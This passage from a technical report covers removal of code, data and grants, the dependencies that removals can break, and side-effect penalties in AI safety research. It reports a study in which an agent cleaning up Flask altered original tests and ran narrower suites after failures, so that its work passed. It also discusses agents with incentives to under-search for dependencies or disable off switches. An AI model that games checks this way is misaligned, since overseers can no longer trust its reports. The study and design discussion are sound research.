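| Grants cancelled while scholars were on leave | Missing information | Not from the description alone |

A better model would make fewer reading errors, and some of the missing information would be easy to provide. In 2025, OpenAI had models that could take in more than 50 times as much text as Lavingia's tool used, but he said he had to use an older model that the VA had already contracted for. A newer model given the whole contract would probably have found the passage on the safety of ceiling lifts.

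Other relevant facts would not appear anywhere in a contract. The tool flagged more than 500 contracts because VA employees could supposedly do the work easily. That depended on the department having enough suitable staff, and Lavingia acknowledged that it was under a hiring freeze. A model could have taken the freeze into account if someone had mentioned it in the prompt.

The humanities grants had similar dependencies. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, says NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to work on her book. The agency could have found that condition in its own rules, but DOGE's review covered only the spreadsheet. Lee Jasperse had won a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society that relied on $30,000 from NEH. He lost the fellowship when that money was cut, and says he had turned down other major work to take it.

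A model could find such dependencies only if it had access to other records, could ask the people involved, and had a user who wanted to know about them. Fox and Cavanaugh ignored objections from the head of the agency, so they would probably have ignored the same objections from a model.

Better models could also make the remaining faults harder to notice. Anyone who checks the contract can see that $34 million is the wrong value, but finding the error in a fluent explanation of why a hospital's internet service is unnecessary takes some knowledge of how hospitals work.

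### Reinstatement that does not restore

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the cancellation notices but did not order it to pay grantees immediately. The Authors Guild, one of the organisations that sued, says grantees may need to file a separate lawsuit in the Court of Federal Claims to get the money. By the end of June 2026, NEH had begun restoring grants.

NEH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026) shows that reinstating a cancelled grant takes much more than reversing the decision. Grantees must fill in a form about whether they still have the staff and capacity to finish the project. NEH can refuse to reinstate a grant if an organisation can't find qualified people to do the work, even if it lost its original staff because of the cancellation. NEH may take several months to process all the forms.

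Each reinstated project gets three months to restart, plus an extension. In one of NEH's examples, a project that should have ended in March 2026 is reinstated that July and now ends in October 2027, 19 months late. NEH will not add money to cover the disruption. Grantees who kept working without the grant can claim eligible costs from that period, which favors those who could afford to continue over those who had to stop.

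Reinstatement does not make the cancellation reversible, because the agency can give Kadetsky a new grant period but not the year for which she had arranged leave. The cancellation is compensable only if the remaining loss is limited and the grantees accept it, and many of them had gone to court because they did not accept it.

In an earlier order in 2025, McMahon barred the government from spending the cancelled grants' money on anything else while the case continued. This preserved some of what reinstatement needed and worked somewhat like soft deletion, because grantees could not use the money but it could still be restored. No similar order could keep a research team together for a year without pay. According to NEH's *Award Reinstatement Instructions*, applicants whose awards were pending or at the offer stage in April 2025 also have nothing to reinstate.

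Researchers had similar difficulties after other federal cancellations in 2025, although there is no evidence that AI selected those grants. A judge in Boston ordered the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, to restore about 900 grants. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Their NIH Grants Are Back. But Nothing Is Back to Normal* (2025) reports that scientists had already stopped studies midway and laid off staff, and found resuming complicated. NPR (2025) reports that state humanities councils had also laid off staff and cancelled programmes before a court ruled in their favour.

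A funding gap permanently damages some research. If a clinical trial tests patients' blood every month and loses its funding for six months, a new grant can't replace the six missed tests. The trial may then be unable to answer the question it was designed for, even if all the patients and staff return.

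## Estimating what depends on a target

DoorDash's agents could look up a flag's live setting in a company record. Most targets have no such record, so anyone who wants to remove them has to estimate what depends on them. An agent can search code for references to the target, check logs of what has used it, or model how its removal would affect things that never use it directly. Each method can miss dependencies, and simple arithmetic shows how much usage logs can miss.

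### Searching code for references

*Static analysis* finds dependencies by reading code or configuration without running it. It usually produces a *dependency graph*, a map with an arrow from each program, function or table to whatever it uses. An agent checks a target by following the arrows backwards from it. If no arrow points to the target, nothing in the mapped code refers to it.

Norman (2023) describes how Google uses such a graph in Sensenmann, a system that finds and deletes unused code. Suppose the programs main1 and main2 use the libraries lib1 and lib2 respectively, and both use a shared library. People still run main1, but nobody has run main2 for over a year. Sensenmann keeps main1 and the two libraries it depends on, lib1 and the shared library, and proposes deleting main2 and lib2 together. By April 2023, it was making over 1,000 such proposals a week and had deleted nearly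 5% of Google's C++ code.

Tests complicate this because Google runs them automatically, so a test of lib2 would keep running even if nobody needed lib2. If those runs counted as use, Sensenmann could delete only untested code. It therefore tries to keep or delete a library and its test together, but it can't always determine which library a test is for. One test may check both a compressor and a decompressor, while another checks a web server and uses an address encoder only to do so. In both cases, the graph shows one test with arrows to two libraries but not why the test uses each one, so Sensenmann has to infer from their names which libraries are being tested.

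Static search tools also differ in how much they find. At DoorDash, one file contains a flag's name, a second the function that looks up its value, and a third the code that acts on that value. Chandratre and Datar say that older cleanup tools, which match patterns in code syntax, couldn't follow those connections.

Even a good tool can miss a reference that a program creates while running. The tax program from the start of this report might build the folder's name by joining "tax_" to the current year. A search for "tax_2026" would then find nothing, even though the program opens that folder every January.

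Static analysis also misses users whose code it doesn't read. *A Longitudinal Study of Dependency Reclassifications in JavaScript Projects* (Liu, Bogdan and Baudry, 2026) describes a case from stripes-core, a component of an open-source system for managing libraries. In February 2021, its maintainers moved their build tools into a separate package and removed 62 packages from the project's requirements. They restored all 62 the next day because the change had caused compatibility problems with other software, including a separate package, stripes-cli. Searching only stripes-core's code could not have shown what stripes-cli needed.

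### How Meta combines code and usage records

*Runtime evidence* comes from recording what is used while a system runs. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, combines it with static analysis in SCARF, its system for removing unused code and data. Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) describes how the system handles code:

1. It builds a dependency graph covering the company's main programming languages.
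2. It adds usage records, such as which web addresses receive requests.
3. It searches all the code for the target's name as plain text, in case a program refers to it in a way the graph doesn't capture.
4. It proposes deleting whatever no active code can reach, and an engineer reviews the proposal. In some languages, Meta trusts the analysis enough to skip the review.

For example, a program may contain a table that maps the address "/photos/" to code called PhotosController. The graph shows that a visit to the address would run this code, but not whether anyone visits. If the logs show no requests, SCARF can remove both the table entry and PhotosController.

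An earlier version of SCARF checked each piece of code separately, looking for pieces that nothing referred to. It missed obsolete functions that call each other, because each still had a reference to it. A later version analysed the whole dependency graph, which shows that no active code reaches either function. This change increased the amount of code SCARF removed from one of Meta's largest codebases by nearly 50%.

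According to Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023), SCARF counts how often real services read each type of data. It ignores reads by backup systems, which copy data whether or not anyone needs it. If it finds neither traffic nor references in code, it notifies the responsible team and, without waiting for a reply, blocks access for a trial period and then deletes the data.

A single reference in code can stop this process, even one in a debugging script that nobody runs any more. SCARF keeps the data until someone, or its own code cleanup, removes the script. Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) explains that if engineers delete data before the code that writes it, that code may create more data to delete.

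By October 2023, Meta's SCARF had deleted more than 100 million lines of code in five years, through over 370,000 proposed changes. In the last of those years, it also removed petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data belonging to 12.8 million data types in 21 storage systems. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) can be read to mean that SCARF deleted 104 million lines in a single year, but Meta's posts give the period as five years.

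Combining the two kinds of evidence did not eliminate mistakes. Meta says SCARF has wrongly deleted code because it misinterpreted a reference created at run time, and that some of these deletions reached the live system. Meta doesn't say how many. In its data cleanup, engineers often find data that SCARF has wrongly marked as in use, and only rarely find data wrongly marked as unused. This is to be expected, since SCARF treats any reference as a reason to keep something.

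That caution has a drawback, because unused code can cause trouble too. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (Mockus, Rigby and colleagues, 2025) compares changes made to files in the three months before engineers removed unused code from them with changes made in the three months after. The changes made before the cleanup included 76% of those that caused an outage and 57% of those that didn't. These shares imply that the odds of a change causing an outage fell by more than half. The paper reports a roughly fivefold fall, which doesn't match its own percentages. It also doesn't compare outages in these files with those in similar files that nobody cleaned up, so something else may have contributed to the improvement.

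### What a quiet period can rule out

SCARF treats data as ready for deletion if it finds no sign of use. Whether that is safe depends partly on how long the system has been watching. Suppose there is a fixed chance *p* that something will use a target on any given day, and each day is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no use in *n* days is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably compatible with *n* quiet days, statisticians commonly look for the one that makes this chance 5%:

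(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, after 90 days without use, the upper limit on the chance that something uses the target on a given day is 3/90, or about 3.3%. So a target that something uses about once a month could plausibly go unused for 90 days.

The limit means that if the daily chance of use were above 3.3%, 90 days in a row without use would happen less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the target is 95% likely to be unused, because that probability also depends on how many targets of that kind are still needed.

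Many programs run on a schedule, so their uses are not independent. A randomly chosen 90-day window has about a 75% chance (1 − 90/365) of missing a job that runs once a year. The table compares irregular use with a yearly job.

| Quiet days | Upper limit on daily chance of use | Average gap at that limit | Chance of missing a yearly job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10 days | 92% |
| 90 | 3.3% | 30 days | 75% |
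| 180 | 1.7% | 60 days | 51% |
| 365 | 0.8% | 122 days | 0% |

The risk adds up when an agent checks many targets. If 20 of a company's 1,000 database tables serve yearly jobs spread evenly over the year, a 90-day check would make about 15 of those 20 look unused.

The date a target was last used can be more informative than how long it has gone unused. In August, the agent in the tax example found that nothing had opened the folder for seven months, which put the last use in January, when many yearly financial tasks take place. An agent that noticed this could have asked the accountants about the folder or waited until February.

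A full year of observation would still miss some uses. Meta gives the example of a feature built for a large event held once every few years. It thinks building a new feature for the next event is usually better than maintaining the old one in the meantime. That is reasonable for code that engineers can replace, but not for data that nobody can recreate.

Emergency uses are even harder to rule out. Mockus and colleagues list two risks of deleting code that looks unused: people may need it in an emergency, or it may be part of unfinished work. By the rule of three, ruling out a use that happens on average once every five years would take about 15 years without a use. Waiting to see whether someone uses a kill switch or a recovery program is therefore impractical, so an agent has to find out what the target is for.

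The rule also works only if the log would have recorded any use. Norman notes that some Google programs run in environments that send no logs, so Sensenmann has a list of code it must not propose deleting. An agent can test a log by using something itself and checking that the use appears. The agent also needs to check what the log measures. DoorDash's 90-day limit counts the days since anyone last changed a flag, but a program may read an unchanged flag thousands of times a day.

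Even when a log shows use, someone has to decide whether it matters. If a web address for a discontinued product gets one request a day, Meta leaves the decision to an engineer, who can tell SCARF to proceed. One request could come from a forgotten monitoring program or from a customer who has no alternative, and the count alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Forecasting indirect effects

References and usage logs can identify what uses a target directly, but a removal can also harm something that never used it. Suppose a shop keeps copies of popular product pages in a *cache*, so that its database doesn't have to assemble them for every visitor, and an agent deletes the cache to save memory. The product pages still work, because they use the database when there is no cache. But the extra requests slow the database so much that customers can't pay, even though the payment system never used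 the cache.

Ecologists model this kind of effect by giving each link a sign and a strength. In a simplified version of Macquarie Island, cats suppress rabbits with strength *a* and seabirds with strength *c*. Rabbits suppress vegetation with strength *b*, and vegetation helps seabirds with strength *d* by sheltering their nests. Removing one unit of cats then has these effects:

- Rabbits increase by *a*.
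- Vegetation decreases by *a* × *b*.
- Seabirds lose *a* × *b* × *d* because there is less vegetation.
- Seabirds gain *c* because cats no longer eat them.

The total change in seabirds is *c* − *abd*. With the invented values *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.9, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, this is 0.2 − 0.36 = −0.16, so removing the cats harms the birds. If the modeller doesn't know that seabirds need vegetation and leaves out that link, *d* is 0 and the forecast becomes +0.2, which would favour removing the cats.

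With the other values fixed, removing the cats harms seabirds whenever *d* is greater than *c*/(*ab*), or about 0.28. A modeller who knows about the link may need only a rough study to find out which side of that threshold *d* is on. In the model, managers can avoid the harm by keeping rabbit numbers steady while removing the cats, because the vegetation then doesn't shrink and the seabirds gain the full 0.2.

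This model is much simpler than a real island. It treats every effect as proportional and ignores time, whereas seabirds benefit as soon as the cats are gone and may not suffer from the loss of plants until years later. It also leaves out feedback, such as rabbits starving after they eat most of the vegetation. The seabirds on Macquarie gained quickly from the removal of the cats, so the model's negative result is not an estimate for the island.

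#### Forecasts for Macquarie Island

Ecologists often know the sign of a link but not its strength. One solution is to run the model many times with different strengths and see which results keep appearing. If each of the four strengths above is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, seabirds gain in 87.5% of runs. (The average value of *abd* is 1/8, and that is also the chance that *c* falls below it.)

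That percentage depends on the arbitrary choice of range, so it is not the probability that real seabirds would gain. A missing dependency can also make the forecast look more certain. If every run leaves out the vegetation link, 100% of them predict a gain.

*Qualitative modelling of invasive species eradication on subantarctic Macquarie Island* (Raymond, McInnes and colleagues, 2011) used many possible models to study the planned removal of rabbits, rats and mice. Bergstrom, who had argued that removing the cats caused the rabbit boom, was a co-author. The group published its forecasts in February 2011, a few months before helicopters baited the whole island.

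| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Removing all three pests works better than removing one or two | Managers removed all three, so nobody could compare |
| Tall tussock grass and nesting seabirds recover | Tussocks spread widely, and several petrel species bred more successfully |
| Mice may survive | The mice were gone by 2014 |
| Two introduced birds, redpolls and starlings, may multiply and affect plants and invertebrates | Hard to judge, because there was little money for monitoring |

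Pyper reports in *Subantarctic islands in the spotlight* that mice survived in nearly half of the modelled scenarios that targeted all three pests. Rats were thought to keep mouse numbers down, so removing the rats would help any mice that survived the poison. Eradications on other islands had also failed more often with mice than with rats. Springer records that the project eradicated all three species. This one success doesn't show that the warning about mice was wrong, since the model also had them eliminated in just over half of the scenarios. The warning also gave managers a reason to search especially carefully for mice.

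The forecasts were therefore reasonably good on the main benefits, but this is a weak test because the vegetation had already recovered once when rabbit numbers fell, so ecologists could have predicted much of the recovery without a model. The model was probably more useful for identifying risks. Buckley, Han and colleagues make a similar case in *Predicting the ecosystem-wide impacts of eradication with limited information* for a Boolean model, which uses yes-or-no statements instead of quantities. From their results, they recommended controlling rats along with cats, starting where valued native species were at risk.

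#### Why population counts are not enough

Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues are much less optimistic in *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024). They used data from 110 miniature ecosystems, each containing three to five species of single-celled water organisms. Researchers had counted every species daily for 19 days, so the data were far better than what is available for most islands.

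For each ecosystem, the group found 500 versions of a standard population model that fitted the counts about equally well. They then simulated reducing one species and checked whether the 500 versions predicted the same increases and decreases in other species. They called a forecast clear if at least 85% of the versions agreed. The forecasts were ambiguous for 91% of the simulated changes. The type of relationship between species, such as predator and prey or competitors, was clear in fewer than 1% of cases.

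One reason is that the models have many unknowns. A five-species model needs 35 numbers, including the effect of each species on every other, and very different sets of numbers can produce almost the same population curves. The reductions were simulated, so the 91% measures how often the models disagreed with one another, not how often they were wrong about a real removal. But a manager who had fitted only one model would not have known about the disagreement.

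Raymond's group started with a known food web, whereas these models inferred the links from population counts alone. The difference suggests that watching populations is a poor substitute for knowing which species eat which. Software engineers have an advantage because code records many links exactly, and they can often test the rest on a copy of the system. But like the ecologists, they still have to infer links when an effect passes through something shared, such as the shop's database.

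### What agents list when they intend to remove

A list of dependencies also depends on why someone made it. Kitada, Higo and Kula (2026), in *Agentic Dependency Transformations*, studied an agent using GPT-5.4 to work on Flask, a popular Python toolkit for building websites. Flask relies on packages written by other people. The researchers asked the agent to list all of these packages in some sessions, and to find and remove them in others. They ran each task with and without the files where Flask records its packages.

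| Task | Packages listed, with project files | Packages listed, without project files |
|---|---|---|
| List all packages | 114 | 28 |
| Remove packages | 43 | 21 |

With the project files, the removal session left out 71 packages that the listing session had included. Of these, 52 appeared only in a file that also records the packages that other packages need, and 19 appeared only in documentation or build tools. Leaving them out was often sensible, because when a package is removed, the packages that only it needs usually become unnecessary too. But a package named in an installation guide may matter to people who follow that guide, so someone predicting the effects of a removal would want it on the list.

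The researchers ran each session only once and had no definitive list to compare with the agent's. The difference could therefore be partly due to chance, and the longer list was not necessarily more accurate. The study does suggest that an agent planning a removal may decide what counts as a dependency with that removal in mind.

The agent's judgement of what it could safely remove also changed. On its first attempt, it left 27 of the 64 packages in place because it had found no safe way to remove them. A researcher then told it once to remove the rest, and by the end it had removed all 64. Some of the first refusals may have been too cautious, since the agent could sometimes preserve a package's function by copying its code into Flask. But its most common method was to remove or simplify the feature or development tool that needed the package.

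Flask's tests passed at the end, but this is weak evidence that everything still worked. The agent had added or changed tests during 57 of the 64 removals, and in at least one removal it changed an original test to check for different behavior. In another case, a broad set of tests failed, and the agent decided that the failure was unrelated to its change and ran a narrower set. The researchers recommend checking the result with the original tests, which the agent should not be able to edit.

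#### When people remove packages in batches

Human programmers misjudge these removals too. Liu and colleagues traced the history of 33,087 JavaScript projects. In 26,187 of them, developers had removed a package or changed its declared role, for example from "needed by users" to "needed only by developers". Of these projects, 33.1% later restored a package they had removed. This figure makes removal look riskier than it was, because a project with hundreds of removals counts even if it reversed only one. Only about 7% of the individual packages that developers had removed or reassigned were removed and then restored to the same role.

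Developers often removed many packages at once. The study found 1,133 cases in which they later restored packages from such a batch, and in 62% of these they restored only some of them. Those batches had therefore mixed packages the developers could do without with packages they needed, or came to need. Removing smaller groups would have made it easier to find the package that caused a problem.

A removal can be safe when it is made and still need to be reversed later. In 2018, the maintainers of terra-dev-site, a tool for building documentation websites, removed 11 packages because they had started using another package's setup instead. This made terra-dev-site dependent on that package, and when the maintainers stopped relying on it in 2021, they had to restore five of the 11.

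Problems could also take a long time to appear. Restored packages that the project needed when running returned a median of 180 days after removal. Some returned because of new needs, as at terra-dev-site, but a team that monitored for only 90 days would have missed many of the returns. Liu and colleagues recommend checking batch removals with static analysis, runtime evidence and a trial removal in an isolated copy.

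### Separating the inventory from the removal

An agent rewarded for removing things has a reason to look less carefully for dependencies, since each one it finds makes its task harder. One safeguard is to have a separate session, with no removal goal and no permission to delete anything, list what depends on each target. A person or another agent then decides what to remove. The agent that carries out the removal can add dependencies to the list but can't take any off it.

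For each target, the inventory should record what the agent checked and what each check could have missed. An entry for the tax folder might look like this:

| Check | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search code for the folder's name | No matches | Names that a program builds while running |
| Read the access log | Last opened in January | Other yearly or rarer uses, and computers without a log |
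| Ask the likely users | Accountants not yet asked | Unknown |
| Trace indirect effects | Not checked | Unknown |

The last two rows show that the agent has not yet asked the people most likely to know whether the folder is used. Without those rows, the entry would suggest that it was unused. An entry that lists no dependencies should always show whether anyone has looked for them.

DoorDash already gives the two steps to different agents, with an engineer's check in between. Chandratre and Datar did not test the system without this separation, so its good results don't show how much the separation helped. The Flask study makes it plausible that separation helps, but a proper test would run both arrangements many times on systems whose dependencies the researchers already knew.

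Separating the two steps also gives the inventory time to go out of date. SCARF recalculates its plan for removing a product every day because engineers keep changing the code. An agent should likewise repeat the quick checks immediately before it deletes anything. At DataTalks.Club, the set of resources that "terraform destroy" would delete changed during the cleanup, so a list made at the start would have been wrong by the time the command ran.

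## Penalising side effects in an agent's objective

Each removal needs its own inventory of dependencies. Since 2016, researchers have also tried adding a general penalty for side effects to an agent's objective, so that nobody has to list everything the agent should leave alone. These methods work well in small simulated worlds. They are less suited to removal goals, because a successful removal is itself a lasting change and a penalty can cover only the effects the agent can predict.

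### An objective that mentions only the target

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* scores what the agent does. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its score doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase but can't foresee everything else the robot might damage. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each gigabyte it freed would be rewarded for deleting the 60-gigabyte tax folder, regardless of what was in it.

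Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change in general, or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact. They expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the existing state of things may reflect what people want. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the idea as:

total reward = task reward − *β* × *d*

Here *d* measures how far the world is from a *baseline*, a state chosen for comparison, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. Ideally, *β* is large enough that an agent walks around a vase, but small enough that an agent asked for an omelette still breaks the eggs.

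Simple choices of *d* work badly because they give the same penalty to side effects of different severity. If *d* counts every change equally, the agent is penalised as much for moving a box as for wedging it permanently in a corner. If *d* records only whether the agent could return to the baseline, breaking one vase carries the same penalty as breaking a hundred. This second choice would make a cleanup dangerous, because an agent that had permanently deleted its target would already have incurred the full penalty and could delete everything else without increasing it.

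### Relative reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*, which measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*c*, *s*), 0)

- *N* is the number of possible states, and Σ adds up the results for every state *s*.
- *c* is the current state and *b* is the baseline.
- *R*(*x*, *s*) is the reachability of *s* from *x*. In the simplest version, it is the probability that an agent starting in *x* and trying to reach *s* ever gets there. Another version gives less credit for slower routes.
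- max(…, 0) counts losses of reachability and ignores gains.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed *attainable utility preservation*. It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

*d* = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*a*) − *Q*ᵢ(nothing)| ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(nothing)

*Q*ᵢ(*a*) is the reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. *Q*ᵢ(nothing) is the same quantity if it did nothing now. Each Σ sums over all the auxiliary goals, and the division keeps the penalty from depending on the scale of the rewards.

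Suppose a server holds the only remaining copy of last year's orders and a spare log that is also stored in an archive. Each file can be present or absent, so there are four possible states. If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four.

If the agent deletes the log, it can still fetch the archived copy, so all four states remain reachable and the relative reachability penalty is 0. If it deletes the backup, it can never again reach the two states that contain the backup, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

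To measure attainable utility, suppose the auxiliary goals are reading the log and restoring the orders, each worth 1 if the agent does nothing first. If the agent deletes the log, it must fetch the copy to read it, and the delay lowers the value of reading the log to 0.9. Deleting the backup lowers the value of restoring the orders to 0.

| Action | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
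| Delete the spare log | 0 | (0.1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.05 |
| Delete the only backup | 0.5 | (0 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 |

If deleting either file earns a task reward of 1 and *β* is 1, the agent prefers to delete the log under both measures. But if the backup is the only file it can delete, it deletes the backup, because 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 is more than the 0 it gets for doing nothing. It leaves the backup alone only if *β* is at least 2.

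The attainable utility penalty applies to gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off switch can better pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. The drawback is that the agent also has less reason to make improvements.

### Choosing the baseline

The starting state is the obvious baseline, but using it penalises the agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt to stop the customer eating it. An agent cleaning a shared server could similarly stop colleagues from replacing old files.

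The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own success. In another test, the agent earns reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. An agent rewarded once for uninstalling a harmful program could likewise then reinstall it.

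The *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is penalised once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it later. However, comparing only the immediate results misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact just after the action, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalised. The usual remedy is to simulate what would follow from acting and from doing nothing, then compare the two outcomes.

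Even then, the agent may not clean up after itself. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens a door to go to a shop. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. An agent that pauses a company's backups during a cleanup would likewise have no incentive to restart them.

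### Results in simulated worlds

Most tests of these penalties use *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced one where a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. Krakovna and colleagues used this test along with the sushi and vase tests. The table shows their results for the version of relative reachability that gives less credit for slower routes.

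| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the customer's sushi alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps the vase off the belt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeps the box out of the corner | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A penalty based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline failed the box test with all three baselines. These results are a best case, because the researchers gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and chose *β* for each test using a score that included the side effects. A designer who hadn't foreseen those effects wouldn't have that score.

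Turner and colleagues' method passed all five of their gridworld tests, while relative reachability with the inaction baseline passed three and an agent with no penalty passed two. They attributed their method's better result to its baseline and to counting gains as well as losses, and expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same choices. Surprisingly, randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough, and in one test the agent needed only five. Damage that interferes with one goal often interferes with many others, so an agent can protect something useful without knowing what people want it for.

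Gridworlds have few states and usually only one thing the agent can break. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0*, from Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread far. They thought the existing impact measures needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large and changeable.

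In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) managed to penalise side effects using a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from images of the agent's random exploration. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which had no effect on its task reward.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Task reward, compared with the same agent |
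|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

The penalty worked worst on the only removal task, where it prevented a quarter of the side effects. A cruder penalty on any change from the starting state prevented far more of them on that task, but the agent also earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward. One removal task is too little evidence to conclude that removal is generally harder to make safe, but the large reductions in side effects on the building tasks are not good evidence about removal.

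### Keeping future tasks possible

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues start from the reason that side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. An agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. They therefore add a reward for keeping future tasks possible:

extra reward = *β* × *D* × Σ *F*(*i*) × *V*ᵢ

*F*(*i*) is the probability that *i* will be the next task, and *V*ᵢ is how well the agent could do that task from the current state. If the task would take *n* steps, *V*ᵢ is *γ*ⁿ, where *γ* is slightly below 1, so quicker tasks are worth more. *D* is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − *γ* before that, which keeps the agent from collecting the full extra reward at every step.

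On its own, this reward makes the agent take the customer's sushi, because it might need the sushi later. The researchers therefore calculate how many steps the task would have taken if the agent had done nothing so far, and use that number if it is larger. If the agent now needs three steps but would have needed five, it gets *γ*⁵. The agent gains nothing by making a task easier than it would have been, and it can ignore tasks that would have become impossible anyway.

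When the researchers could calculate these values exactly, the agent avoided every side effect and left the sushi alone. In a larger test, the exact calculation ran out of memory, so they estimated the values with a neural network, which reduced side effects from 3 per attempt to about 1.

The researchers made every possible state equally likely to be the next goal. On a company's server, recreating a forgotten temporary file would then count as much as producing the annual tax report. A company could instead set *F* from its calendar and job schedules. This would protect the tax folder in August because the report is due in January, but only if somebody knew about the report and included it.

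### Inferring what people want from what they left in place

Chesterton argued that if there is a fence, somebody put it up for a reason. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) based an algorithm on a similar argument. If Alice has been walking around a room for some time and a fragile vase in the middle is still intact, she has probably been avoiding it.

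The algorithm describes a person's preferences as weights on features of the world, such as the number of broken vases. For any set of weights, it simulates how someone with those preferences could have behaved and adds up the probabilities of all histories that end in the observed state. It then searches for the weights that make this state most probable and adds them to the agent's task reward.

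Unlike a general penalty, this method can allow a side effect that people want. In one test, a toy train needs batteries, and the supply shrinks permanently with each one used. The agent sees that someone has used a battery and that the train is running, and infers that Alice wants the train to run, so it replaces the battery when needed, even though its instructions don't mention the train. An agent with a relative reachability penalty lets the train stop.

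The method fails when the vase is far from any route Alice would have taken. An intact vase is then little evidence of her preferences, so the agent breaks it, although relative reachability would have protected it. This failure disappears if the agent doesn't know where Alice started because, for all it knows, she might have had to walk around the vase.

A folder may have survived for years on a half-empty disk only because nobody had a reason to delete it. Its survival is much better evidence that someone wants it if the disk has filled up several times and people deleted other folders each time. An agent would need to know the disk's history to tell the two cases apart.

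Shah and colleagues supplied the features by hand and assumed that the agent knew exactly how its world worked. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models and could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it. This makes the approach more practical, but copying a skill is quite different from recognising which old files people still need.

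### What happens when the goal is removal

The penalties would help with some removals. Deleting a folder that has no copy makes many states unreachable, while moving it to an archive does not. A relative reachability penalty would therefore give an agent a reason to archive the tax folder instead of deleting it, even if the agent had no information about the tax program. The January report would still fail, but someone could restore the folder and run the report again.

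If the agent can't make a copy, it has to decide which losses to accept. Suppose a server holds a folder of old downloads and the tax folder, and neither has a copy. A model that contains only these folders has four states. Deleting either folder makes two of those states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 in both cases.

Suppose the model also records whether the tax report exists, which gives eight states. The program hasn't written the report yet, and can do so only while the tax folder exists. Deleting the downloads makes four of the eight states unreachable. Deleting the tax folder makes six unreachable, because it also rules out every state that contains the report.

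| Action | Penalty if the model omits the report | Penalty if the model includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the downloads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete the tax folder | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Only the second model gives the agent a reason to prefer deleting the downloads. Raising *β* in the first model would not help, because it would discourage both deletions equally.

An agent's false belief can remove the penalty. At DataTalks.Club, Claude thought it was deleting duplicates, which Terraform could have created again. A relative reachability penalty calculated from that belief would have been close to zero.

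Setting *β* is also harder for a removal goal. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering the weight until the agent does useful work, and Krakovna and colleagues use the highest weight that still lets it finish the task. For an ordinary task, either method rules out unnecessary damage. But if something depends on the target, the agent can finish only by breaking that dependent thing, so both methods give a *β* low enough to allow the damage.

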